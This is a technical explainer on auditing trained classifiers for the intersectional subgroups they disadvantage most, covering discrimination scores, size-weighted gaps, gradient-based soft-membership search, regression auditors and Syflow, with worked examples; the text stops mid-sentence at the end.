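# Finding the subgroups a trained classifier disadvantages most: the search as an optimisation problem

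## What it means for a model to disadvantage a subgroup nobody named

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse, or defendants at high or low risk. Fairness checks on classifiers usually consider one attribute at a time, comparing men with women or one race with another. A subgroup audit looks for combinations of attributes, such as women under 25, whose members a trained model treats worse than everyone else, and it starts without a list of combinations to check. Any group found by the auditor, the person or algorithm doing the search, raises three questions: whether it is the worst-treated group in the data, whether the gap in treatment exists outside that data, and whether the gap is discrimination.

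### How fair averages hide an unfair combination

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, illustrate the problem with a model that satisfies parity for race and for age, yet rejects "blue people aged 0-18" disproportionately often. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there are two races, blue and green, and two age bands, with equally many people in each of the four cells, and the model accepts them at these rates:

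| | Aged 0–18 | Over 18 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Green | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares the two races finds that the classifier approves 50% of each, and an auditor who compares the two age groups finds the same. Yet the classifier refuses four out of five young blue people. The overall rates still match because it approves older blue people and young green people unusually often. When overall rates are equal, a shortfall in one subgroup must come with a surplus elsewhere in the same race and elsewhere in the same age group.

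*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme version of the example, in which a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that parity for a group does not imply parity for its parts, a problem they called subset targeting. In their example, an advertiser targets the members of one group who are likely to want the product and the members of the rest of the population who are very unlikely to want it. Both groups can see the advertisement equally often, even though the people outside the first group who would have wanted the product don't see it.

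This happens outside toy examples too. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, a since superseded OpenAI language model, score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100, with randomly assigned names that signalled race and sex. Black candidates overall scored only 0.074 points below white candidates, a borderline statistically significant difference. But Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, while Black women scored about 0.16 above white women, and the two effects nearly cancelled. If an employer had hired everyone who scored 80 or more, Black men would have had a 1.4 percentage-point lower chance of being hired than comparable white men, and Black women a 1.7-point higher chance than those same white men. These effects are small, but the average for Black candidates hides most of the penalty for the men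 and has the wrong sign for the women. The researchers' later summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models they covered from that period favoured women and most marked Black men down.

That experiment didn't require a search because two attributes with two values each make only four cells, and a person can look at all four. Twelve such attributes make 4,096 cells, which is too many to check by hand.

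### What counts as worse treatment

A favourable prediction is the output a person would want, such as an approved mortgage or a low risk score. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds for a group when the rate of favourable predictions is the same inside and outside the group.

This is one of the simplest measures available, and its faults are well known. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes two. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. If two groups repay their loans at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a model that predicts every repayment correctly. A gap in favourable predictions is therefore not enough to show discrimination in the legal sense.

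Hardt and colleagues propose alternatives that use the true outcome. Equalized odds requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition on true positives, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Kearns and colleagues work mostly with false positive rate parity, which requires that, among people whose true label is negative, the model wrongly labels the same share positive in every group. Whether false positives are the errors to compare depends on what the labels mean. If positive means "will reoffend", a false positive wrongly marks a person as dangerous. But a false positive benefits a loan applicant when positive means "will repay", so the auditor should compare false negatives instead.

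Demographic parity still has a large practical advantage because it can be measured without true outcomes. These are often unavailable. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022) build their search on demographic parity and note that an auditor can substitute other group measures.

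### Two scores, and when they disagree

Demographic parity either holds or fails, and a search needs something it can maximise. Write S for a group, p for its share of the population and fav for a favourable prediction. Bajaj and colleagues define the discrimination score as

DScore(S) = P(fav | outside S) − P(fav | S).

The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the group does worse than everyone else. For the young blue people in the table, the rate inside the group is 0.2 and the rate outside it is 0.6 (the average of 80%, 80% and 20%), so the score is 0.4.

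Kearns and colleagues use a different quantity, the size-weighted gap:

Gap(S) = P(S) × |P(fav) − P(fav | S)|.

A classifier counts as fair at level γ if no group under consideration has a gap above γ. For young blue people the gap is 0.25 × |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.075. Němeček and colleagues interpret the gap as a departure from independence. It measures how far the share of people who are both in the group and favourably treated differs from what it would be if membership and treatment were unrelated. The gap can also be read as a count of missing approvals. In a population of 1,000, the model would have accepted 75 more of the 250 young blue people if it had accepted them at the overall rate.

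The two scores differ only by a factor that depends on size. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside the group:

P(fav) = p × P(fav | S) + (1 − p) × P(fav | outside S).

Subtracting P(fav | S) from both sides leaves (1 − p) × DScore(S) on the right. Multiplying by p and taking the absolute value then gives

Gap(S) = p(1 − p) × |DScore(S)|.

The discrimination score and the size-weighted gap always rank disadvantaged groups of equal size in the same order, but they can rank groups of different sizes in opposite orders. Suppose one group makes up 1% of the population and has a discrimination score of 0.5, which could mean that the model accepts 30% of its members and 80% of everyone else. Its size-weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.005. A second group makes up 40% of the population and has a discrimination score of only 0.2, but its size-weighted gap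 is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, almost ten times as large. An auditor choosing between them would pick the small group by maximising the discrimination score and the large group by maximising the size-weighted gap.

Neither auditor is wrong, because the small group's members are individually much worse off, while the large group accounts for far more refusals. Kearns and colleagues included size in the measure for statistical reasons, since nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. As a result, the measure exempts small groups entirely. With γ at 0.01, a model could refuse every member of a 1% group, accept everyone else, and still pass with a size-weighted gap of 0.0099. Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups is an inadequacy of this kind of method, but they think it is still worth evaluating the groups that have enough data.

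The search has to account for group size. The discrimination score has no size term, so Bajaj and colleagues add limits on the share of the population the group may take up, and let the auditor set them. In their example, a bank's policy is violated only when the model discriminates against at least 20% of its clients.

Because the size-weighted gap is an absolute value, a group and its complement (everyone not in it) always have the same gap. A search over rules that allow both may therefore return the favoured side, so the auditor has to check the sign of the difference before the absolute value is taken. Němeček and colleagues show that the false-positive version of the measure equals the share of people with negative labels times the ordinary gap computed on those people alone. A search written for demographic parity therefore also works for false positives, once the auditor drops everyone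 with a positive label.

### Which groups a search may return

A subgroup here is a set of people picked out by a rule over their attributes, and the group class is the full set of subgroups that a search is allowed to return. Even when nobody names a subgroup in advance, someone has to choose the attributes and the kind of rule. Kearns and colleagues use protected attributes, such as race, sex or disability, and their auditor need not see the model's other inputs or even know that they exist.

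Most of the literature uses one of two classes of subgroup. A conjunction requires several attribute values at once, as in "blue and aged 0 to 18". A linear subgroup contains the people whose weighted sum of attributes reaches a threshold. For example, if being disabled, foreign-born and under 25 each count for one point and the threshold is two, the subgroup is everyone with at least two of the three characteristics. No single conjunction can define that subgroup. Any conjunction of yes-or-no attributes is also a linear subgroup, because each required value can count for one point and the threshold can be the number of required values. The worst linear subgroup is therefore at least as badly off as the worst conjunction, on either score.

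Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, consider linear subgroups, the larger class, much harder to interpret than conjunctions. They add in their 2026 paper that a linear rule may pick out a union of several partial groups when the auditor wanted one. But conjunctions require continuous attributes such as age to be cut into bands, which loses information, and Bajaj and colleagues blame that loss for the poor results of some rival methods.

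Even conjunctions are numerous. A conjunction over d yes-or-no attributes can require each attribute to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so there are 3^d rules, including the empty rule that covers everybody. Twelve such attributes give 531,441 rules. An attribute with v values offers v + 1 choices, so the number grows faster when attributes have more values. ACS Income, one of the census datasets that Němeček and colleagues use, has ten age bands, six regions of birth, two sexes and nine races, which gives 11 × 7 × 3 × 10 = 2,310 possible rules. Leaving out the empty rule and the 1,080 rules that fix all four attributes gives the 1,229 subgroups that Němeček and colleagues report.

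ACS Public Coverage, drawn from the same 2018 survey of Californians, covers 138,554 people and has twelve protected attributes, which define 56,008,799 subgroups. Each person belongs to about 4,100 of the subgroups, one for nearly every selection of attributes, so the average subgroup has about ten members. Because a few subgroups are enormous, the typical one is smaller than that. With fourteen attributes, there are more than 5.7 billion subgroups. Checking a single subgroup only requires comparing two rates, but checking them one after another soon becomes impractical.

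### Why the rules need a limit

An auditor has to limit which sets of people count as subgroups, because searching over every possible set gives the same maximum score for any classifier that accepts some people and refuses others. Let S be the set of everyone the model refused. The rate of favourable predictions is 0 inside S and 1 outside it, so the discrimination score is 1, the highest possible value. Even a random lottery would get this score.

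Weighting each group's gap by its size does not stop an unrestricted search from simply returning the people the model refused. If the model accepts a share q of the population, the refused make up 1 − q of it and their acceptance rate is q below the overall rate, so their size-weighted gap is q(1 − q). No other set of people can have a larger one, because adding an accepted person or leaving out a refused one lowers it. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about errors. If the auditor may define the group after seeing the mistakes, any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the people it misclassified.

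A discrimination score can therefore be interpreted only relative to the rules allowed for defining groups. A score of 0.4 for a group described by race and age means that those two attributes are associated with very different treatment. The same score for an arbitrary list of names is uninformative, because a list with a score of 1 could have been chosen instead.

The restriction has to cover the form of the rules as well as the attributes. With enough detailed attributes, every person has a unique combination of values, so an auditor who can join any number of conjunctions with "or" can write a rule that selects exactly the refused applicants. A single conjunction cannot do that, but it can still select just one refused applicant, which is another reason to set a minimum group size. Even a class of simple rules, if it is large, will contain some groups that look badly treated in a sample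 by chance.

### What the search has to deliver

Bajaj and colleagues define the task as follows. Given a trained model, a dataset and a set of sensitive attributes, the auditor must find the group that the model disadvantages most and a small set of key attributes that separate this group from everyone else. They turn the search into a continuous problem that gradient descent can solve. Finding the group lets the auditor measure the size of the gap. The key attributes, together with the rule that uses them, describe who is affected, so somebody else can find the same kind of people in new data and check whether the gap is still there.

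Most fairness software measures disparities only across groups or attributes that the user specifies. Bajaj and colleagues surveyed the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, Google's What-If Tool and the audit toolkit Aequitas, and all of them required the user to supply the groups or the sensitive attributes before computing how unequal the treatment was. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*, part of the documentation for another widely used library, describes how to compute measures for intersections of attributes that the user selects, and warns that some intersections may have few or no members. Tools like these would reveal the disparity in the table's model if the user thought to cross race with age. With twelve attributes, there are 66 pairs and 220 triples to consider.

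The two kinds of tool are no longer clearly separate. The *Getting Started* guide for the current version of AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) lists a "bias scan" function that takes the data, the true outcomes and the model's predictions, and returns a disadvantaged subgroup with a score. The user does not have to name any group beforehand.

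## Turning the search into a continuous optimisation problem

Gradient descent minimises a function by taking many small steps downhill, or maximises it if the sign is reversed. It works only if the function changes smoothly, and the discrimination score does not. If an auditor shifts a rule's threshold slightly, usually nobody crosses it and the score stays the same, but when someone does cross, the score jumps. Bajaj and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each person a probability of belonging to the group and then adjusting the probabilities.

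### Soft membership

This probability, the soft membership, is a logistic function of the person's attributes:

m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)).

Here x is the list of a person's attribute values, θ is a list with one weight per attribute, and θ·x is the weighted sum. The logistic function turns this sum into a membership value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The auditor now searches over weights, so with a hundred attributes there are a hundred numbers to adjust, however many subgroups those attributes define. An attribute with a weight of zero has no effect on membership, so the key attributes are the ones with non-zero weights.

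Age and income can enter the sum as numbers, whereas conjunctions need them split into bands. Some newer methods also avoid bands, but without using gradients. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), for example, adapts a test from psychometrics to build a tree-based audit.

A group defined by a cut-off on m(x) is a linear subgroup, but the printed formula doesn't cover every linear subgroup because it has no intercept (a constant added to the weighted sum). If blue and young are coded as +1, and green and older as −1, then selecting only the young blue people from the opening example requires the weighted sum to be negative for older blue people (θ₁ − θ₂ < 0) and for young green people (θ₂ − θ₁ < 0). No pair of weights satisfies both conditions. With an intercept of −1 and both weights at 1, the sum is 1 for young blue people and negative for everyone else.

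An auditor can also solve the problem by giving each attribute value its own yes-or-no column. Everyone then has a 1 in exactly one of the race columns, so those columns together can replace a constant. Bajaj and colleagues may have done this, since they count 94 categorical attributes in the Adult census data. With any other coding, it is safer to add the constant and exempt it from the limit, described below, on the number of attributes.

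### The expected score

Suppose the auditor draws a group by tossing a biased coin for each person, with m(x) as the chance of heads. The discrimination score of the resulting group is then random, and Bajaj and colleagues maximise its expected value. Write f(x) = 1 if the model's prediction for a person is favourable and 0 if it isn't, and 1(x in S) = 1 if the person lands in the group. The rate of favourable predictions inside the group is

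P(fav | S) = Σ f(x)·1(x in S) / Σ 1(x in S),

where both sums run over everyone in the data. The expected value of 1(x in S) is m(x). Substituting it above and below the line gives

inside rate = Σ f(x)·m(x) / Σ m(x),

and the same steps for the people left out give

outside rate = Σ f(x)·(1 − m(x)) / Σ (1 − m(x)).

The expected discrimination score is the outside rate minus the inside rate. Both are weighted averages over the whole dataset. A person with a membership of 0.9 has a weight of 0.9 in the inside rate and 0.1 in the outside rate. Every term changes smoothly with θ, so the score now has a gradient.

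In a small example, ten people differ in one attribute, x. The model gives a favourable prediction to one of the five people with x = +1 and to four of the five with x = −1.

| Weight θ | Membership if x = +1 | Membership if x = −1 | Inside rate | Outside rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.277 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.457 |
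| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.578 |
| towards infinity | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

At a weight of 0, everybody is half in the group, so the two averages are equal and the score is 0. As the weight grows, the five people with x = +1 move into the group and the others move out. The expected score approaches 0.6, the ordinary discrimination score of the group x = +1, but doesn't reach it at any finite weight. As the weight becomes more negative, the reverse happens and the score falls towards −0.6.

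Bajaj and colleagues make a fairly harmless mistake in the derivation. They justify taking the expectations of the numerator and denominator separately by stating that the two are independent once the weights are fixed. They are not independent, because every favoured person who joins the group adds one to both. Even independence would not justify the step, since the expected value of 1/size differs from 1 divided by the expected size.

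With tiny groups the error is visible. Take one favoured person with a membership of 0.9 and one refused person with a membership of 0.1. The formula gives an inside rate of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. There are four possible draws:

- The favoured person is alone in the group, with probability 0.81, and the rate is 1.
- Both people are in, with probability 0.09, and the rate is 0.5.
- The refused person is alone, with probability 0.01, and the rate is 0.
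- Nobody is in, with probability 0.09, and there is no rate.

Averaged over the draws that produce a group, the rate is (0.81 + 0.045)/0.91, or about 0.94.

With a hundred copies of each of the two people, the formula still gives 0.90, and the true expectation is about 0.9007. In a large group, chance inclusions and exclusions mostly cancel. If the expected size is M, the actual size typically varies by no more than about √M, a fraction 1/√M of the expected size. The error in the ratio depends on the square of that fraction, so it is at most roughly 1/M. For a group that must contain at least 10% of 1,000 people, that is about 0.01. The error also disappears as memberships approach 0 or 1, because chance then has little effect on who is included.

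The expected score can also be read as a gap between two weighted averages, without the coin tosses or any assumption of independence. Jansche (2005), in *Maximum Expected F-Measure Training of Logistic Regression Models*, had used the same device to train a classifier to maximise the F-measure, a ratio that combines two kinds of accuracy. He replaced the counts in the ratio with sums of logistic probabilities, which he presented simply as approximate counts.

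### Limits on size and on the number of attributes

The full problem is to choose θ so as to

maximise: expected score − λ·C(k, θ)

subject to: α ≤ average membership ≤ β.

The average of m(x) over the data is the expected share of people in the group, so the auditor uses α and β to limit the group's size. Bajaj and colleagues set them to 0.45 and 0.55 in their case studies, and also tried ranges as wide as 0.1 to 0.9. In the ten-person example, the average membership is 0.5 at every weight, so the limits have no effect there.

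The term C(k, θ) is the average absolute value of all the weights except the k largest, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The auditor chooses k, the maximum number of attributes that the description of the group may use. *The Trimmed Lasso* (Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder, 2017) analyses a penalty of this form. Unlike the usual lasso penalty, which applies to every weight, it does not penalise the k largest.

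That difference matters here because soft memberships get close to 0 or 1 only when some weights are large. In the ten-person example, raising the weight from zero improves the expected score by at most 0.3 per unit. A lasso penalty with λ = 1 would subtract 1 per unit, so the best weight would be exactly zero and the search would return no group, despite a gap of 0.6 in the data. The trimmed penalty with k = 1 subtracts nothing, so the weight can grow.

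Bertsimas and colleagues also describe an exactness property for least-squares regression, where the trimmed penalty sets all but k weights to exactly zero once λ passes some finite value. That guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the discrimination score. Bajaj and colleagues chose λ = 1 by trial, because C had fallen to around zero on all their datasets at that value. The same λ may not work on another dataset, because C is an average. With 100 attributes and k = 5, for example, each of the small weights adds only λ/95 per unit to the penalty.

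A more awkward problem is that the ranking of the weights depends on the attributes' units. Suppose the best rule gives age a weight of 0.05 per year and gives a yes-or-no attribute, such as being foreign-born, a weight of 0.3. With k = 1, we keep foreign-born and drop age. If we measure age in decades instead, the same rule gives it a weight of 0.5, so we keep age and drop foreign-born.

The usual fix is to standardise the attributes by dividing each by its standard deviation, but this introduces a bias too. A yes-or-no attribute that holds for half the population has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that holds for 1% has a standard deviation of about 0.1. For the same effect on membership, the rare attribute therefore gets a fifth of the weight after standardising and is more likely to drop out of the top k. This is a problem when the search is meant to find badly treated minorities.

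Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that the choice of scaling can change which features a lasso regression keeps. They fitted lasso regressions to four real datasets, once after standardising and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. In one dataset, triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first scaling all had coefficients of zero under the second. They also prove that the lasso shrinks the coefficients of unbalanced yes-or-no features more than those of balanced ones unless the analyst divides each feature by its variance, which makes the estimates noisier. Their results are for linear regression, but an audit that ranks weights by size also depends on the features' units. Bajaj and colleagues do not specify a scaling. An auditor could at least run the search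 under two or three scalings and check whether it returns the same key attributes.

When each attribute value has its own column, k limits the number of columns, so a rule that needs three race columns uses three of the k allowed.

### Climbing, and getting stuck

To handle the size limits, Bajaj and colleagues use the penalty method, which replaces a constraint with a penalty subtracted from the objective when the constraint is broken. A standard version subtracts a multiple of the squared violation and raises the multiple until violations become negligible. They adjust θ by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the objective's slope from randomly chosen records at each step. They took 2,500 steps with a learning rate (the number multiplied by the slope to get each step) of 0.1, and scaled down any slope vector whose length exceeded 5.

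Leaving the penalties aside, the slope of the expected score with respect to the weight on attribute j is

−Σ m(1 − m)·x_j·[(f − inside rate)/Σm + (f − outside rate)/Σ(1 − m)].

For a refused person, f is 0, the bracket is negative or zero, and the step moves the weights towards that person's attribute values. For an accepted person, the step moves the weights away from those values. The factor m(1 − m) is largest at a membership of 0.5 and nearly zero close to 0 or 1, so people with memberships near 0.5 have the most influence. In the ten-person example, the slope at a weight of zero is 0.3, and the first step takes the weight to 0.03. After 2,500 steps the weight is about 5.7, with an expected score of 0.596.

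The main attraction of the method is that the work per step grows linearly with the number of attributes and doesn't depend on k, whereas checking every conjunction of up to k attributes takes time that grows exponentially with k.

The search may stop at a local optimum, a point from which every small step makes things worse although a better point exists elsewhere. Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge this. A concave function (one shaped like a single dome) has no such points, but the expected score isn't concave even with one weight, because its slope increases until the weight reaches zero and then decreases. If the ten-person search started at a weight of −10, the slope would be about 0.00005, and 2,500 steps would move the weight by only about 0.01, leaving the search on the group the model favours most. Nobody would choose −10 deliberately, but an attribute with large raw values, such as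 income in dollars, can produce equally extreme weighted sums from tiny starting weights.

The trimmed penalty adds local optima where the search can get stuck. Suppose there are four equally large sets of people, defined by two attributes coded −1 or +1. The model accepts nobody with +1 on both, 40% of those with +1 on the first only, 60% of those with +1 on the second only, and everybody with −1 on both. The discrimination score is 0.6 when people are split by the first attribute alone and 0.4 when they are split by the second. Let k = 1 and λ = 1, and start with weights of 0.01 and 0.02. The second weight is larger, so it is exempt from the penalty. The first is penalised by 1 per unit and improves the score by at most 0.3 per unit, so it shrinks to zero while the second grows. The search ends at 0.4, but it would have ended at 0.6 if the starting weights had been swapped. With a hundred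 attributes, the penalty on each small weight is much weaker, so this particular problem matters less.

Jansche's F-measure objective was also not concave, so he ran the optimiser several times from random starting weights and kept the best result. Doing the same here takes little extra computation, and if the runs end on very different groups, the auditor has reason to distrust any single run.

### From weights back to a group

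To turn the optimiser's weights into an actual group of people for the auditor, Bajaj and colleagues first keep the k weights with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They then define the group as everyone with a membership of at least 0.5.

Setting small weights to zero does little damage if the penalty has already made them negligible, but whether a weight is negligible again depends on the attribute's units. A leftover weight of 0.001 barely changes the weighted sum when the attribute is yes-or-no, but on an income of 50,000 dollars it adds 50, which is enough to decide a person's membership by itself.

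The cut-off can change the result much more. Suppose the limits are 0.45 and 0.55, and a sample of 100 people looks like this:

| People | Model's decision | Soft membership |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | refused | 0.99 |
| 60 | accepted | 0.51 |
| 20 | accepted | 0.01 |

The expected share is 50.6%, within the limits, and the expected score is 0.39. After the cut-off the group contains 80 people, well outside the limits, and its discrimination score is 0.25. If the middle membership changes from 0.51 to 0.49, the expected score rises only to 0.40, but the cut-off now returns just the 20 refused people, whose discrimination score is 1 and whose share is too small. Size limits alone can cause this kind of problem. Three blocks of 20, 60 and 20 identical people can't be combined into a group of between 45 and 55, so the optimiser can satisfy the limits only by giving some people memberships between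 0 and 1.

The same difficulty arises in training fair models. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) examined methods that replace a yes-or-no decision with a continuous stand-in, and found that a classifier could be perfectly fair by the stand-in and highly unfair in its actual decisions. The worst cases used the raw weighted sum as the stand-in. Adding a constant to everybody's sum then leaves the measured fairness unchanged, although it moves people across the decision threshold. The logistic function is a better stand-in because it levels off, so no single person can count for more than one, but it still differs from the thresholded rule whenever many people have values near 0.5.

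An auditor should therefore recompute and report the share and the discrimination score for the group that the cut-off produces. The first algorithm in Bajaj and colleagues' paper applies the size limits during the optimisation but doesn't check them again afterwards.

### Rewriting the rule as a decision tree

A list of key attributes and weights doesn't much help a bank manager or a judge. In Bajaj and colleagues' example, knowing that race, skin colour and age separate the group from everyone else doesn't tell anyone which races or ages the model disadvantages. So they translate the rule into a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions, such as "younger than 25?", that determines whether someone is in the group.

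They label each person as inside or outside the group, and train a tree to predict the label from the key attributes alone. Each path through the tree is a conjunction, so the translated group may be a union of several conjunctions. Because the tree splits on one attribute at a time, it may need many splits to imitate a weighted sum, so they prune it. Pruning adds a penalty ψ for every end point and removes branches whose gain in accuracy doesn't outweigh their penalty. The algorithm raises ψ in small steps and returns the last tree whose group still meets the size limits.

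This stopping rule does not depend on the discrimination score. In the earlier example, the group was people with at least two of three characteristics: disabled, foreign-born and under 25. If all eight combinations are equally common and the model refuses exactly the people in this group, the linear rule has a score of 1 and covers half the population. A tree needs up to three questions to reproduce it exactly. Pruning cuts this tree in one step to a single question, such as "disabled?", because the branches below it prevent too few errors to justify the end points they add. Disabled people are also half the population, so the tree still meets the size limits and the algorithm returns it. But the model accepts 25% of disabled people and 75% of everyone else, so the score falls from 1 to 0.5.

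Bajaj and colleagues acknowledge that this step gives up some of the discrimination score for interpretability, and report that the loss was slight in their experiments. The example shows that it can be larger. As a safeguard, an auditor can stop pruning once the score drops below, say, 90% of its original value. If the cut-off has already produced a group outside the size limits, a tree that copies that group faithfully will also select a group outside them.

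### What a suboptimal group proves

Bajaj and colleagues reply to the worry about local optima that the search doesn't have to find the worst group to be useful. Any group it finds gives a lower bound on the worst gap, so if it returns a group with a discrimination score of 0.4, the model treats some group in the data at least that badly. Anyone can check the score by taking the group's rule and counting favourable predictions on both sides of it, regardless of how the search found the group or whether its derivation was sound.

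This is a good argument, and it answers most of the faults above. Independence, rounding and pruning affect which group the search returns, and the recount measures how badly the model treats that group. However, the bound must be computed from the final group, after truncation, cut-off and pruning, because the expected score at the end of the optimisation is not a bound.

But a search that returns a highest score of 0.05 doesn't show that the model is fair, since it may never have reached the region containing a group with a score of 0.5. Nor can an auditor use the search to compare two models. If it finds 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, the first may still have the larger worst gap. To rule out a worse group, an auditor needs a method that can prove its answer optimal, such as the integer programs of Němeček and colleagues.

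The explanation can also be wrong even when the bound is correct. In the example with two attributes, the run that ended at 0.4 proved a gap of at least 0.4, but it named the second attribute when the first was worse. A company that corrected its model only for the second attribute could leave the larger gap in place.

The bound also covers only the data searched. A group with a score of 0.4 among 1,000 applicants may have a smaller gap, or none, among the next 1,000. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that a simple boundary makes a chance finding less likely, but that claim needs separate evidence.

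### Using other fairness measures

Bajaj and colleagues skip the derivations for measures other than demographic parity. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, supply most of what is missing. They wanted to train fair models for known groups, and wrote a large family of fairness measures as ratios of two sums over a group's members. They also allow a person to belong to a group to some degree between 0 and 1, so soft membership fits straight into their formulas. Let y = 1 if the person's true outcome is good, such as repaying a loan, and 0 otherwise, with f and m as before. The inside rates are then:

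| Measure | Inside rate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Σ m·f / Σ m | favourable predictions among everyone |
| Equal opportunity | Σ m·f·y / Σ m·y | favourable predictions among people with good outcomes |
| False positive parity | Σ m·f·(1 − y) / Σ m·(1 − y) | favourable predictions among people with bad outcomes |
| Predictive parity | Σ m·f·y / Σ m·f | good outcomes among people with favourable predictions |
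| Accuracy equality | Σ m·(f·y + (1 − f)(1 − y)) / Σ m | correct predictions among everyone |

Replacing m with 1 − m gives the outside rate. For the first three measures, the new discrimination score is the outside rate minus the inside rate, and the rest of the method stays the same. For the others, the auditor has to decide which direction counts as worse, because a lower rate of good outcomes among approved applicants, for instance, may mean the model was more lenient to that group.

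Buyl and colleagues found that measures like predictive parity, which have the model's prediction in the denominator, are much harder to enforce in training. An audit avoids this difficulty because the model is fixed. Each person's f is a known 0 or 1, and only m changes.

Disparate impact is a ratio of two rates, so the search should minimise the rate inside the subgroup divided by the rate outside it. Equalized odds involves two gaps, which the auditor has to combine, perhaps by taking the larger or by adding them.

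The size limits α and β also need care under equal opportunity, because the rate includes only people with good outcomes. A group of 200 out of 1,000 applicants meets a 20% minimum, but if only five of the 200 would have repaid, the rate is calculated from those five. Applying α and β to the people in the rate's denominator avoids this.

The size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues turns out to be easier to handle than the discrimination score. Without the absolute value, and with F for the overall rate of favourable predictions among n people, the gap for a group is the sum of F − f(x) over its members, divided by n. Its expected value is

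(1/n)·Σ m(x)·(F − f(x)).

This expectation contains no ratio, so it is exact and needs no independence assumption. In the ten-person example, it rises from 0 at a weight of zero towards 0.15, which matches the conversion between the two scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). Tiny groups score close to zero, so the auditor can drop the lower size limit. The logistic function remains, however, and a gradient search can still get stuck.

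## Other searches that use gradients or regression

The size-weighted gap is a sum over the group's members, each contributing (F − f(x))/n, so Kearns and colleagues can restate the search for the worst group as cost-sensitive classification, a standard learning problem in which every label has a cost for every person. Leaving someone out of the group has a cost of 0, and including them has a cost of −(F − f(x))/n, so including refused people lowers the total cost and including accepted people raises it. Of the labellings that the group class allows, the one with the lowest total cost gives the group with the largest size-weighted gap.

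### Replacing the search with a regression

Finding exactly which linear subgroup has the lowest total loss can take impractically long, so Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use an approximation in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. Their GerryFair software uses the same method as its auditor. The method fits two linear regressions on the protected attributes, one to predict the loss from including a person in the subgroup and the other to predict the loss from leaving them out. It includes a person if the predicted loss from doing so is lower.

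The cost of leaving a person out is always zero, so the first regression predicts zero for everyone. The group is therefore everyone whose predicted cost of inclusion is negative. This is a linear subgroup whose weights are the regression coefficients. Least squares has an exact solution, so the auditor doesn't need a learning rate or a starting point, and the fit can't stall before reaching the solution. The auditor also doesn't need to set a minimum group size, because a group of only a few refused people always has a tiny size-weighted gap.

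However, least squares minimises the squared error of the predicted costs, which does not always maximise the gap. In the opening example, each race and each age band has an acceptance rate of 50%, so the average cost of inclusion is zero for all of them. The best-fitting regression predicts zero for everybody, so the auditor finds nothing, although young blue people are a linear subgroup with a gap of 0.075. In a real sample, chance would move the coefficients slightly away from zero, and the auditor would return whatever group they defined.

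The same thing happens with Kearns and colleagues' example of black men and white women. Adding a column for each pair of attributes solves the problem for pairs, but twelve yes-or-no attributes require 66 extra columns. A gradient search starts on the same flat spot if all its weights are zero, but it can climb from other starting points.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor may miss a larger disparity. As a check, they reduced the protected attributes in one dataset to two and measured the gap directly for a grid of 400 linear rules. A missed disparity matters more in GerryFair than in a one-off audit. GerryFair trains a fair model by repeatedly using the auditor to find the worst group and penalising the gap there, so it can't correct a gap that the auditor never finds.

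### Learning a readable rule by gradient descent

One of their datasets has 18 protected attributes, and a list of 18 weights is hard to read. Subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining dating from the 1990s, looks instead for short rules that pick out people with unusual outcomes. Most of its methods search combinations of conditions and require numerical attributes to be divided into bands first. *Learning Exceptional Subgroups by End-to-End Maximizing KL-divergence* (Xu, Walter and colleagues, 2024) introduced Syflow, which learns the rule and the cut-offs together by gradient descent.

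Syflow gives each attribute an interval from α to β and replaces the yes-or-no condition "x lies in the interval" with

π(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((α − x)/t) + e^((x − β)/t)).

The temperature t controls how sharp the edges are. For the condition "aged 18 to 25" with t = 1, a 21-year-old scores 0.94 and a 27-year-old scores 0.12. At t = 0.25, the scores are almost exactly 1 and 0. Syflow lowers the temperature during training, so the condition starts out smooth enough for gradient descent and ends up as an ordinary interval.

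The conditions then have to combine into an "and". Multiplying them is the obvious way, but 50 conditions that each score 0.9 have a product of only 0.005, and the gradients become tiny too. Syflow uses a weighted harmonic mean instead:

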